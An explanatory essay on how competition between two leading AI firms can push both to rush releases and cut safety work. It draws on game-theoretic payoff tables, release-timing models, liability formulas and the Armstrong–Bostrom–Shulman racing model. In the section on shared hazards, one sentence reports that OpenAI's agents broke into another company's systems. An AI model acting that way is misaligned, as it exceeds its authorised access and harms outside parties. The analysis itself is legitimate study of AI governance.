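# When two large AI firms race: how rivalry can cost both of them quality and safety

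## What is a race between two firms, and how can both lose it?

An AI race is a competition between developers to build and release the most capable AI model first. When two firms lead the field, each mostly watches the other, and each may release early and cut its safety work because it expects the other to do so. Both can then end up worse off than if they had both taken their time. Economists have modelled races to develop new technology since the late 1970s, mainly to find out how rivalry changes the speed of research. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, add a danger missing from the older economic models: research that gets too far ahead of safety work can cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits.

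The firms compete over frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. They sell access to these models. Consumers subscribe to a chatbot, while businesses often pay by the amount of text that a model reads and writes. Lately much of the money has come from coding agents, programs that write software with little supervision. Hindustan Times, in *Anthropic's giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI*, put the weekly users of OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, at 1.2 billion, almost 100 million of whom pay for it. Former OpenAI employees founded its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and sells mainly to businesses. Goldman Sachs, the lead bank on Anthropic's stock-market listing, expects the company to take in $53 billion in 2026, against the $35 billion that OpenAI expects for itself. (The figures don't quite compare: Anthropic counts the full price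 of sales through cloud partners, and OpenAI leaves out the partners' share.)

Firms hurry because they expect a first-mover advantage, a lasting gain in customers, data or capability for whoever releases first. ChatGPT, for example, came out in November 2022, ahead of its imitators, and none of them has overtaken it in popularity. Some investors still count that head start among OpenAI's strengths, as Asianet Newsable reported in *Anthropic Is Public*.

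"Lasting" is the doubtful word in that definition. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was nearly three times Anthropic's, yet in the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic sold $17 billion worth of AI and OpenAI sold $10 billion. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that no model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has stayed on top for long, and that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old. Customers evidently move to new models fast, but it is less clear that they would move to a rival's, since many of them may have gone from one Claude model to the next. Still, a firm can have good reason to rush for a lead that it expects to hold for only a few months.

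A more durable advantage would come from models that speed up research on their own successors, because such a lead could compound. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus Anthropic filed before its listing, Mowshowitz (2026) takes building such models to be the company's core business plan, and reads the company as claiming that it will lose to its rivals without them. But this is a forecast by a firm that was selling shares, and it may be wrong.

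Observers have disagreed about which two firms are in the race. In early 2023 they were Google and Microsoft, which had put a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine. By 2026 most accounts had moved on to OpenAI and Anthropic. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post of late November, called the frontier a two-horse race between them. Eight days later Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, used the same phrase for Anthropic and Google, arguing that Anthropic's listing had made it much harder for OpenAI to raise money on public markets. Analysts had already argued in June that investors might not have the appetite for two such listings at once, so going first could be decisive, as Washington Examiner reported in *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*.

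A race between two firms is a simplification. Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI all sell their own models, as do Chinese developers such as Moonshot, whose Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that open models, which anyone may download and modify, are on average only about four months behind closed ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* of "a sizable number of actors" able to build powerful AI. Some rivals also own shares in others. Google is a shareholder in Anthropic as well as its supplier and reseller, so it recovers part of whatever it loses to Anthropic through its shares.

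Considering only two firms probably makes restraint look easier than it is. A deal between two firms leaves the others free to carry on. And in the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), each lab races harder as the number of labs grows, at least if extra labs don't by themselves raise the industry's overall hazard. The two-firm case is still useful because the incentives are already present and much easier to see.

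Racing means developing or releasing as fast as possible, whatever the state of safety work. Pacing means holding capability development to a speed that safety work can match. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm picks a speed between zero (pausing) and one (racing), while safety advances at a fixed speed between the two. If safety moves at 0.4, a firm that has drawn level with it and wants to pace also moves at 0.4, which is 60% below its top speed but not a pause. Amodei's essay is about pacing in this sense, although it also revealed a delay in training at Anthropic, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

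### Three losses that "destruction" can mean

People who say that two firms in a race will destroy each other may mean any of three losses, which fall on different people.

The mildest loss is a worse product and a damaged reputation. A firm that shortens its testing ships faults that the testing would have caught, and customers notice. That firm bears most of the damage, but some of it spreads to others. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI, even another company's, could cause a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt its business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Companies list every conceivable harm in a prospectus (93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's cover risks), so this is decent evidence that Anthropic recognizes that harm can spread this way, but very weak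 evidence of how large the harm would be.

Rivals can also compete away their profits, even without an accident. The investment research firm Morningstar found that the price of processing the same amount of text at the same level of performance fell by 97%, from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents, TechCentral.ie reported. OpenAI cut the price of one flagship model by 80% in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September. The fund manager Dan Niles, quoted by Asianet Newsable, sees operating margins falling at both leaders while their spending commitments stay massive. This may not ruin either firm. Pejic puts both firms' revenue growth at roughly 50% a quarter, and a Morningstar analyst thinks total spending on AI would not shrink even after a further 90% price cut, if usage keeps growing as it has. Shareholders lose from a price war, but nobody else has much reason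 to prevent one. Customers gain from every cut, and they may also have got the technology sooner because of the rivalry. Without it, the boom in generative AI might have come more slowly, according to Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026).

The worst loss is a disaster that ends both businesses and harms the public, for instance because a firm loses control of a system or someone uses a model to build a weapon. Economists treat this as a shared hazard, meaning that the disaster would harm every firm, whichever one caused it. Fudenberg and Koh assume that it would permanently end both firms' profits, and that the firms consider only that loss, not deaths or damage outside the two companies. The firms could therefore choose a level of risk that suits them both but is far too high for everyone else. Nothing on this scale has happened, although in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems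 of another AI company, Hugging Face. All the firms involved are still in business.

### One table, three games

The kind of trap the firms are in depends on which loss is largest. Suppose firms A and B each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to be careful (finish the safety work, then release) or to rush. The numbers below are payoffs in arbitrary units, with A's first and B's second.

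| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A rushes | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful too and 4 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by rushing. So A does better by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They both rush and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by being careful. Both rushing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither firm can gain by changing its own choice alone. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, which is defined by the order of each firm's payoffs, from best to worst: rushing alone, both being careful, both rushing, and being careful alone.

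Promising to be careful won't solve the firms' problem, because each still gains 1 unit by breaking its promise. Someone outside has to change the payoffs. A fine of more than 1 unit for rushing would be enough, because a firm would then do better by being careful, whether its rival is careful (3 against less than 3) or rushes (0 against less than 0). Firms that meet repeatedly can sometimes manage without outside help, and Fudenberg and Koh's model is about when they can.

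The reward for rushing alone could fall from 4 to 2 if buyers avoid the faulty product or the lead lasts only a few weeks.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A rushes | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A now prefers to be careful too (3 over 2). If B rushes, A still prefers to rush (1 over 0). The game therefore has two equilibria, one where both firms are careful and one where both rush, which makes it an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt. Neither firm wants to cheat, but each is afraid of being the only careful one. With these numbers, A should be careful if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to be careful. If the payoff for being the only careful firm drops from 0 to minus 2, that threshold rises to 75%. The firms lack trust, or a way to check on each other that could replace it. A fine would also work here, but they may not need one.

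For the last version, restore the 4 and let mutual rushing end in disaster, at minus 5 each.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A rushes | 4, 0 | −5, −5 |

This is the game of chicken. A still wants to rush if B is careful, but if B rushes, A would much rather give way and get 0 than rush and get minus 5. In each of the two stable outcomes, one firm rushes and the other gives way, and each firm wants to be the one that rushes. A firm therefore gains by looking unable to slow down. Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion since late 2025 to renting chips and servers, and owes the money however its business goes. A rival could read such contracts as a sign that Anthropic won't yield, even if Anthropic signed them only to get the chips. In a third equilibrium, each firm decides at random whether to rush. With these payoffs, each would rush one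 time in six, and both would rush, causing the disaster, one time in thirty-six.

The chicken table assumes that it takes two rushing firms to cause the disaster. If one is enough, both firms lose 2 units from their payoffs in the first table whenever either rushes. Rushing alone then gives 2, being careful alone gives minus 2, and mutual rushing gives minus 1. This is an assurance game, in which each firm does best by matching the other's choice. A firm that stays careful while its rival rushes suffers the hazard anyway and also loses the market. One firm is enough in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the risk depends only on how far the leading firm has run ahead of safety.

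The firms may also lose nothing by racing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses payoffs under which, in any single round, two unsafe players each earn 2 and two safe players each earn 1. A dilemma arises only because unsafe choices build up a risk of losing everything. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe expect to earn 59 each, and two who are always unsafe expect 68 × (1 − *p*) each, where *p* is the accumulated risk. The unsafe players expect less than the safe ones once *p* passes about 13%. Two firms that put the risk at 5% would be right, by their own estimate, to race, while two that put it at 20% would both want a way out. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is may therefore also disagree about whether racing leaves both firms worse off.

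The outcome also depends on what the firms care about. Anthropic describes itself in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) as a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects. Suppose that A, in the prisoner's dilemma, subtracts 1.5 units from its payoff whenever it rushes, to account for the harm to the public. A is then careful whatever B does. If B gives that harm no weight, it still rushes, but now it wins with a payoff of 4 instead of both firms losing.

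Researchers who sort real risks into these games tend to find that several games fit. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) match capability races to the prisoner's dilemma, the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt, and brinkmanship to chicken. They also had an AI model sort 604 multi-party risks into six standard games, and it assigned each risk to three games on average. They had asked for an inclusive sorting, so the average probably overstates how many games fit each risk, but a race to release frontier models plausibly has elements of the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken.

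The firms' statements don't settle which game they are in either. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators in on its own but will slow development only if the whole industry does. That fits both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, since in both a firm refuses to be careful alone. The games differ in what a firm would do if it were sure of its rival's restraint, and no firm has yet been in that position. In September 2026 Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that development should slow and pledged early access for third-party evaluators, as Hindustan Times reported in *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*. That access might be most of what the two companies need if they are in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma the agreement would fail despite it unless there were a penalty for breaking the agreement.

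## Why would a firm release a product before it is ready?

Testing makes a product better and safer, so a firm will cut it short only if it expects the head start to be worth more than the quality and safety it gives up. Whether two rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game depends largely on how much lasting advantage a firm gains by releasing first.

### Sources of first-mover advantage

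Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, name four possible sources of a lasting advantage in AI: data from users, the cost of switching suppliers, models that help build their successors, and the rising cost of training. They rely on economic reasoning and on reports by competition authorities and other researchers, but don't estimate the size of any of the four.

People's prompts and corrections help a firm improve its model, a better model attracts more users, and those users supply more data. The data should matter most for unusual requests that a developer can't foresee. But the economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright, whom Choi and colleagues cite, argue that this feedback loop is weaker where rivals can get similar data or where extra data soon stops helping. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in sales despite ChatGPT's enormous audience, which is also evidence against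 a strong effect, although chats with consumers may be of little use for training a coding agent.

Switching to a rival becomes harder once an assistant has learned its user's habits, or once a company has built its work around one supplier's model. The evidence on this is ambiguous, because how quickly Anthropic's customers adopt its new models doesn't show whether they would move to a rival's.

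A firm whose internal model is good at programming can build the next model faster. Choi and colleagues point to Google's announcement in 2024 that AI generated more than 25% of its new code. That figure is old, and the share of code AI generates is a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. A more basic problem is that a firm can use a model internally without selling it, so faster programming doesn't by itself explain early release. Fudenberg and Koh allow for this with a deployment lag, the time between when a model exists inside a firm and when rivals can observe it. In their model, a new capability earns the firm nothing until the lag is over. Internal use is therefore a reason to develop quickly, but it is a reason to release quickly only insofar as sales pay for the next round of research.

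The cost of training seems to me the weakest of the four explanations for rushing a release. If each generation of models costs far more than the one before, a market of a given size can support fewer firms. But that doesn't explain why the firms that release first should be the ones that survive.

### A model of early release

Choi and colleagues model two identical firms over two periods. Each firm has a product that may be unsafe, and can either release it immediately or test it in the first period and then decide whether to release it. The researchers don't assign values to most quantities in the model, so the figures below are only illustrative.

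Suppose each product has a 20% chance of being unsafe. A safe product earns 100 per period if it has no competitors. An unsafe one causes an accident as soon as it goes on sale, and its maker pays 500 in liability. Society's loss may be larger than that. The excess is a hazard externality, the part of the risk that falls on others and that the firm leaves out of its decision.

A firm that waits can run a beta test, a trial before general release. The test never flags a safe product as unsafe, but it can miss an unsafe one. If about 20% of products are unsafe and the test catches 85% of those, a product that passes still has a 3.6% chance of being unsafe. Firms keep their test results private.

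Releasing the product shows everyone whether it is safe. If it fails, the firm withdraws it, so the accident happens only once. If it is safe, the firm keeps selling it, and a rival that arrives in the second period gets less than half the market. We assume the early firm keeps 80%.

Finally, the two products tend to be safe or unsafe together, because the firms build them in similar ways. If the risks were independent, both products would be safe 64% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, both are safe 72% of the time, only A's is safe 8%, only B's is safe 8%, and both are unsafe 12%.

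If the tests are perfect and both periods count equally, the payoffs are as follows, with A's first.

| | B tests first | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| A tests first | 44, 44 | 22.4, 45.6 |
| A releases now | 45.6, 22.4 | 34, 34 |

If both firms test first, each has a 72% chance of sharing the market (worth 50) and an 8% chance of having it alone (worth 100), for an expected payoff of 44. If both release now, the second period is also worth 44, because accidents reveal the unsafe products just as tests would have. But each firm loses 10 on average in the first period. With half the market, it has an 80% chance of earning 50 from a safe product and a 20% chance of losing 250 from an unsafe one (0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 250 = −10).

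A firm that releases early while its rival waits takes the whole first-period loss of 20. If both products turn out to be safe, it earns 80 instead of 50 in the second period. There is a 72% chance of this, so the extra 30 is worth 21.6 on average, which leaves the firm 1.6 ahead. If its rival is releasing early anyway, the firm loses only 10 by doing the same and avoids an expected second-period loss of 21.6. Each firm therefore releases early whatever the other does, and together they earn 68 when they could have earned 88. A monopolist with the same product would test first, because it would lose 20 by releasing early and has no rival to get ahead of.

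With perfect tests, and with a period's monopoly profit set to 1, the general condition for this outcome is

δ × P × (*k* − ½) > λ*L* − (1 − λ)

where δ is the weight of the second period relative to the first, P the chance that both products are safe, *k* the share that the early firm keeps, λ the chance that a product is unsafe and *L* the liability. The left side is the value of the head start, and the right side is the expected loss from releasing untested. Choi and colleagues call the result a race to the bottom, a term that usually covers any competition in which each firm lowers its standards because its rival does or may. Their definition is narrower: both firms release early although their joint profit would be highest if neither did.

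If the head start is worth less than the expected loss but more than half of it, there are two equilibria, one in which both firms release early and one in which both wait. For example, if the early firm keeps only 70% of the market, the head start is worth 14.4. Each firm then does better by matching what it expects its rival to do. If the rival tests, a firm earns 44 by testing and 38.4 by releasing early. If the rival releases early, it earns 34 by releasing early and 29.6 by testing. This is an assurance game, and Choi and colleagues call the worse outcome, in which both release early, a race driven by FOMO, the fear of missing out. If the early firm keeps only 60% of the market, the head start is worth 7.2 and both firms wait.

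The prediction therefore depends on a number that nobody in this literature has measured. How long an advantage lasts also matters as much as its size, so a small, lasting advantage can do as much damage as a large, brief one. If the second period counts three times as much as the first, perhaps because testing takes a month and sales go on for three, a 60% share is worth the same 21.6 as before, and the firms race again.

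Similarity between the firms makes early release more tempting because their risks are correlated. Correlation raises the chance that both products turn out safe, in which case the firms have to share the market and a head start is valuable. If the risks were independent, the head start would be worth 19.2, just under the loss of 20, and both firms waiting would be an equilibrium again. Less reliable tests can also add to the temptation. If tests catch only 95% of unsafe products, firms that both wait earn 39.9 each, while a firm that releases alone still earns 45.5.

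One questionable assumption is that the model splits liability along with the market, so a firm that releases alongside its rival risks only half as much as one that releases alone. That may be reasonable for a product that harms its own users one by one, but not for one that causes a single large disaster. If an unsafe product cost its maker the full 500 whatever its market share, a firm whose rival was releasing early would get minus 16 by also releasing early and 22.4 by testing. One firm would then release early while the other tested, as in the game of chicken.

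The other assumption is that withdrawing a product ends the harm it causes. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall a model that people have downloaded or undo an attack carried out with one.

### When each firm waits for the other

Rivalry can also delay a release for too long. This can happen if the risk stays at 20% and the liability at 500, but the two products are always safe or unsafe together, tests catch 85% of unsafe products, and a firm that releases early keeps only 55% of the market. An early release then helps both firms, because it shows for certain whether both products are safe, which the tests can't do. But each firm would prefer the other to go first. A firm that releases alone earns 24 and its rival earns 36. If both release, they earn 30 each, and if both wait, they earn about 26 each. Each firm does better by waiting, whatever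 the other does, but when both wait, they earn about 8 less in total than if one or both had released.

Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry. It can also occur when the risks are unrelated, because a firm may wait, hoping its rival will fail and leave it the whole market.

The kind of failure to expect depends on how likely the product is to be unsafe. For their general results, Choi and colleagues set liability equal to one period's profit and give both periods equal weight. Under these assumptions, releasing at once is in the firms' joint interest if the risk is below 50%. If the firm that releases early keeps 80% of the market, a race to the bottom can occur when the risk is between 50% and about 62%. Between 62% and 73%, the firms may hold back too much. Above 73%, competition causes no distortion, because neither firm would release early whether they decided separately or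 together.

The failures can happen within these bands but don't have to, because the accuracy of the tests and the correlation between the products also matter. The bands also assume that firms with two possible equilibria settle on the better one. Without that assumption, races can occur over a considerably wider range, and FOMO-driven races occur even in the band where insufficient entry is the other danger. The percentages look very high for a product anyone would sell because the liability is so low. If the liability were five times a period's profit, releasing without testing would stop being profitable at a risk of one in six.

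Insufficient entry hurts the firms but may not hurt the public. Choi and colleagues find that welfare is highest when neither firm releases early, provided that an accident would do enough harm to society and the second period doesn't count for much more than the first.

### Other models of release timing

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preliminary paper that has not been peer reviewed, models two firms that can each choose any release date. Quality improves with time, but at a diminishing rate, and the first firm to release gets the larger share of the market. A monopolist would wait until the growth rate of quality fell to the rate at which it discounts future profit. Competition brings the release forward. Suppose the discount rate is 10% a year, and quality starts at zero and approaches its maximum at a rate of 1 a year. A monopolist then waits about 2.4 years and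 releases at 91% of maximum quality. If there are two rivals and the first to release gets 60% of the market, the first release can come after less than nine months, at 51% of maximum quality.

Qi's conclusion that both firms release on that early date looks mistaken. On that date, leading with 60% of the market is worth as much as following later with a finished product. But a firm that released at the same time as its rival would get only 50%, so it would do better to follow. It still follows from the analysis that one firm releases too early. Qi's model also assumes that quality is fixed at release, whereas real firms keep improving their AI models after launch, and this assumption probably makes early release look worse than it is.

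Qi's finding that a compulsory waiting period backfires depends on the same assumption. If firms must submit a finished model three months before release and can't improve it in the meantime, they submit it three months sooner, so the release date stays the same and the product is worse. A minimum quality standard avoids this, at least if a regulator can define one.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies similar reasoning to artificial general intelligence, or AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do. In the paper, a system deployed without any safety research is almost certain to be unsafe. More research time raises the chance that the system is safe, quickly at first and then more slowly. Developers weigh that chance against the prize for being first.

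A firm can also release a model to some people before others. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) compares public release with early access for those who defend computer systems, which leaves attackers one generation behind. In its calculations for five models, from GPT-4o to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, defenders' welfare depends much more on the gap between the two sides' models than on how capable the models are. If everyone gets each new model at once, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34 over the series, and defenders end up about as well off as they began. Early access for defenders might give a firm some of the revenue and feedback of a launch with less of the danger, which weakens the case for rushing a full release.

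### Liability and reputation

The obvious remedy is to make firms pay for the harm they do. Choi and colleagues find that the right amount is less than the whole harm:

*L* = *D* / (1 + *C*)

Here *D* is the total harm to society and *C* is the benefit to consumers for each unit of the firm's profit. A firm doesn't receive the whole benefit of a safe product, so it would be too cautious if it had to pay for all the harm of an unsafe one. If consumers gain as much as the firm does (*C* = 1) and an accident costs society 1,000, the firm should pay 500.

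The first example set liability by this formula, and both firms still released early. The formula makes a monopolist choose as society would, and it aligns the two firms' joint interest with society's, but each firm still gains by getting ahead of the other. Under these figures, society gets 136 from early release and would have got 176 from waiting.

A higher liability could stop the race. In the example, liability above 508 makes waiting an equilibrium again, and above 616 each firm waits whatever its rival does. If tests are perfect, this costs nothing, because a firm that waits never has to pay. If tests are imperfect, it would keep some worthwhile products off the market. A firm also can't pay more than it owns, so liability is a weaker deterrent for the disasters people worry about most. Choi and colleagues therefore want liability combined with measures that shrink the first-mover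 advantage or make the firms' technology less alike, and with direct regulation if those aren't enough.

For a firm, reputation works much like liability. Losing customers after an accident hurts it as much as a fine of the same size, so an expected loss of reputation worth a little over 116 would also end the race in the example. This is a serious objection to the idea that two rivals must always rush. The objection is weaker when the damage spreads to the whole industry, because each firm ignores the part of the backlash that hurts its rival.

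Buyers' demand for reliability may even encourage firms to release a product early, because one that has been on sale for some time without an accident has a safety record that a newcomer lacks. Choi and colleagues note that the early firm's larger market share can partly reflect a premium for proven safety.

### Customers who pay for reliability

Businesses that build on AI models have their own reasons to want safe ones. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI supplier whose customers compete with each other, such as travel agencies that use its model to answer travellers' questions. If an agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency suffers. The supplier and the agencies can both reduce such errors by collecting data and training the model further. The supplier invests first, then negotiates its fees, and the customers decide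 how much training to add before they compete for business.

Competition among the customers generally leads them to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and lets it take business from other agencies. Part of its gain is their loss, so spending that is profitable for one agency can reduce the agencies' combined profit. This is the reverse of a race to the bottom, although Tsoy also finds that fiercer competition can reduce profits and, as a result, total investment in safety.

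The supplier may invest too little, because its work makes the model safer for every customer but it earns only the fees it can negotiate. Suppose it gets half of the gain from each deal and charges a flat subscription, and that quadrupling its safety data only doubles the data's usefulness to customers. As long as the customers do some training of their own, the supplier collects about a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. The customers make up the difference, so the product is just as safe, but at a higher cost. When the supplier does all the training, nobody makes up the difference and the product is less safe. Charging by the amount of text, as AI firms often do with businesses, gives the supplier less reason to invest than a flat subscription does.

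Liability has a limited effect in this setting. If a regulator moves part of the customers' existing liability to the supplier, the supplier raises its fees and safety stays the same. Adding new liability increases investment in safety if training can prevent most accidents. If it can't, the extra cost mainly reduces profits, and investment in safety may fall too.

Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risk and considers only smaller errors that more training data can reduce. Tsoy also assumes that no customer can use AI to drive its competitors out of business. In the main version of the model, the supplier has no rivals, no liability and no reputation to lose. In an extension with competing suppliers, fees fall while investment in safety stays the same. But in the simplest form of that extension, customers are matched with suppliers at random, so no supplier can win customers by being safer.

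No one in Tsoy's model chooses a release date. Business customers may well pay for a more reliable model once it is on sale, but they might not wait for one if a rival's model is already available. That probably depends on how much it would cost them to switch later.

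## Why would a firm cut safety spending when a disaster would ruin it too?

A firm has a reason to be careful when an accident would make it pay damages or lose customers, because it would then fall behind its rival. A disaster that ruins both firms is far worse, but it deters each firm less than its size would suggest, because the firm that adds to the risk bears only part of the loss.

Suppose two firms are worth 100 each. By cutting its safety spending, firm A can work faster and win business worth 8 from firm B. The cut also adds five percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would wipe out both firms, which costs each of them 5 on average. A comes out 3 ahead and B loses 13. If B makes the same cut, the business they take from each other cancels out, and the two added risks leave each firm 10 worse off. Yet neither firm would gain by restoring its safety spending alone, because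 it would give up 8 in business to avoid a risk that costs it 5, and it would still be exposed to the risk its rival was adding.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, even though each firm takes its own ruin fully into account. A ignores the loss of 5 that its cut imposes on B, along with any harm to the public, and together these make up the hazard externality. If A had to count B's loss as its own, it would lose 10 and gain 8 from the cut, so it wouldn't make it. A also wouldn't make the cut if the extra speed were worth only 4, because its own loss of 5 would be larger. So fear of ruin restrains a firm unless the gain from speed exceeds its own share of the damage.

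The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such harm to others as a market failure and says that competition sharpens the trade-off between speed and safety.

Gan asks how much safety an extra month of delay has to buy before a firm will accept it. With two labs, the answer is

2*r* + *κπ*

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning the market, and *π* is the share of the industry's total value that goes to the winner. In Gan's illustrative numbers, a lab accepts the month only if it lowers the accumulated hazard by 0.05, or roughly five percentage points when the risk is small. Two labs deciding together would accept it for a twentieth of that, because a delay they share doesn't change who wins.

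In this formula, the hazard externality doubles the safety each lab demands in return for a month, because the lab counts only half of the hazard it adds. If it counted all of the hazard, the requirement would fall to 0.025, and most of that would come from the contest for the market. These numbers aren't evidence about real firms, since Gan chose *κ* to make three racing labs put half of their computing power into research. But the formula does imply that making each firm answer for its rival's losses wouldn't be enough to end the race if the prize for winning were large.

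### Skill, safety and enmity

Gan keeps safety effort fixed and lets labs choose their speed. An earlier paper, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), models several teams that choose their level of safety as they compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be any value between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Only the winner's safety level affects the risk of disaster, because the other teams never build their AIs.

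A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. For two firms that care only about profit, an enmity of 0.5 would mean the loser gets half as much as the winner.

The number *µ* measures how much skill matters compared with haste. A team can add at most 1 to its score by dropping every precaution. If *µ* is 10, the gap in skill usually decides the race, so teams have little reason to take risks. If *µ* is close to 0, skill hardly counts and the teams take no precautions.

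How much safety two teams choose depends on what they know:

- If neither team knows any capability, even its own, both choose *s* = *µ* / 2*e*.
- If each knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *c* / (1 + *e*).
- If both know both capabilities, the stronger team chooses *s* = *Δ* / *e*, where *Δ* is its lead in capability.

In each case *s* stops at 1.

When *µ* = 1.5 and enmity is at its maximum of 1, two teams that know nothing choose a safety level of 0.75, so the risk of disaster is 25%. If one team lowered its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning would rise by 0.67 percentage points. A win is worth 0.75, so the team would gain 0.005. But it already had a 50% chance of winning, and the cut would make disaster 1 percentage point more likely if it won, for a loss of 0.005. The gain and the loss are equal, so the team has no reason to go lower.

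When each team knows its own capability, weaker teams cut safety more. A team with a capability of 1.2 chooses a safety level of 0.6, while a team with 0.4 chooses 0.2, because it would seldom win otherwise and so has little to lose. The stronger team still wins, and its capability averages 1, so its safety level averages 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%.

When both teams' capabilities are known, the leader's safety level depends on how close its rival is. Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.2 and the rival 0.9. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the rival could win by choosing one just below 0.2. That would give the rival almost a 20% chance of success, which it would prefer to certain defeat because defeat is worth nothing to it at this level of enmity. The leader therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.3, where the rival could win only by taking no precautions, which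 would make disaster certain. The leader then wins, but with a 70% risk of disaster. The average risk over all possible pairs of capabilities is 52%.

### Does it help to know a rival's position?

Armstrong and colleagues' most surprising finding is that teams take the fewest risks when they know nothing. But the effect of learning about the rival, as opposed to learning about oneself, depends heavily on enmity. With *µ* still at 1.5, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

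| Enmity | No capability known | Each team knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 18% | 7% |

At maximum enmity, learning the rival's position slightly raises the risk of disaster. At an enmity of 0.5 it slightly lowers the risk, and at 0.1 it cuts the risk by more than half. When enmity is low, a team would lose little by coming second, so it has no reason to cut safety to overtake. A leader that knows its rival is some way behind can therefore act safely.

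Knowing the rival's skill raises the risk much more when enmity is high and skill matters more. With *µ* at 3 and an enmity of 1, the risk is 15% when each team knows only its own skill and 30% when each also knows its rival's. When teams know only their own skill, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too, which becomes rare as the range of skill widens. But two strong teams can still be close in skill, and if they know it, the leader cuts its safety to stay ahead.

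I'm not sure how high the enmity between two AI firms is. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause (2021)*, which applies the model to companies, gives two reasons why a firm might prefer a rival's victory to a disaster: the first-mover advantage may be weak, and a disaster may damage the wider economy that the firm depends on. Google also owns shares in Anthropic, which should lower Google's enmity further. If a firm has borrowed heavily and would go bankrupt if it came second, its enmity is closer to 1.

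The safest case in the model, where firms don't know even their own capabilities, is also out of reach. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were in effect in that position, since nobody knew how hard the problem was or which approach would solve it. Firms now measure their own models constantly and can test a rival's as soon as it is on sale. The deployment lag still hides a rival's newest work, so firms are somewhere between the second and third columns.

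Other assumptions matter at least as much. The model is too pessimistic in assuming that each team chooses its level of safety only once, since a real firm could take more care as it came to believe that its next system was dangerous. The model also assumes that the loser builds nothing, which is too optimistic because in a real market both firms release their systems and either could cause the disaster. The teams also can't make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can get in the way of trust, so information that is dangerous in a single race could still help firms trying to arrange a slower one.

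### More firms

Adding a third team to the first example, with *µ* at 1.5 and an enmity of 1, raises the risk from 25% to 50% when nobody knows anything, and from about 50% to 63% in the other two cases. With five teams, the risk is between 70% and 75% whatever they know. The risk rises because a team with more rivals is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by taking risks, and because the gap between the best two teams shrinks as the field grows.

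Adding teams can also lower the risk. When skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner. With *µ* at 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five. The decrease is small, and it happens where the risk is already low.

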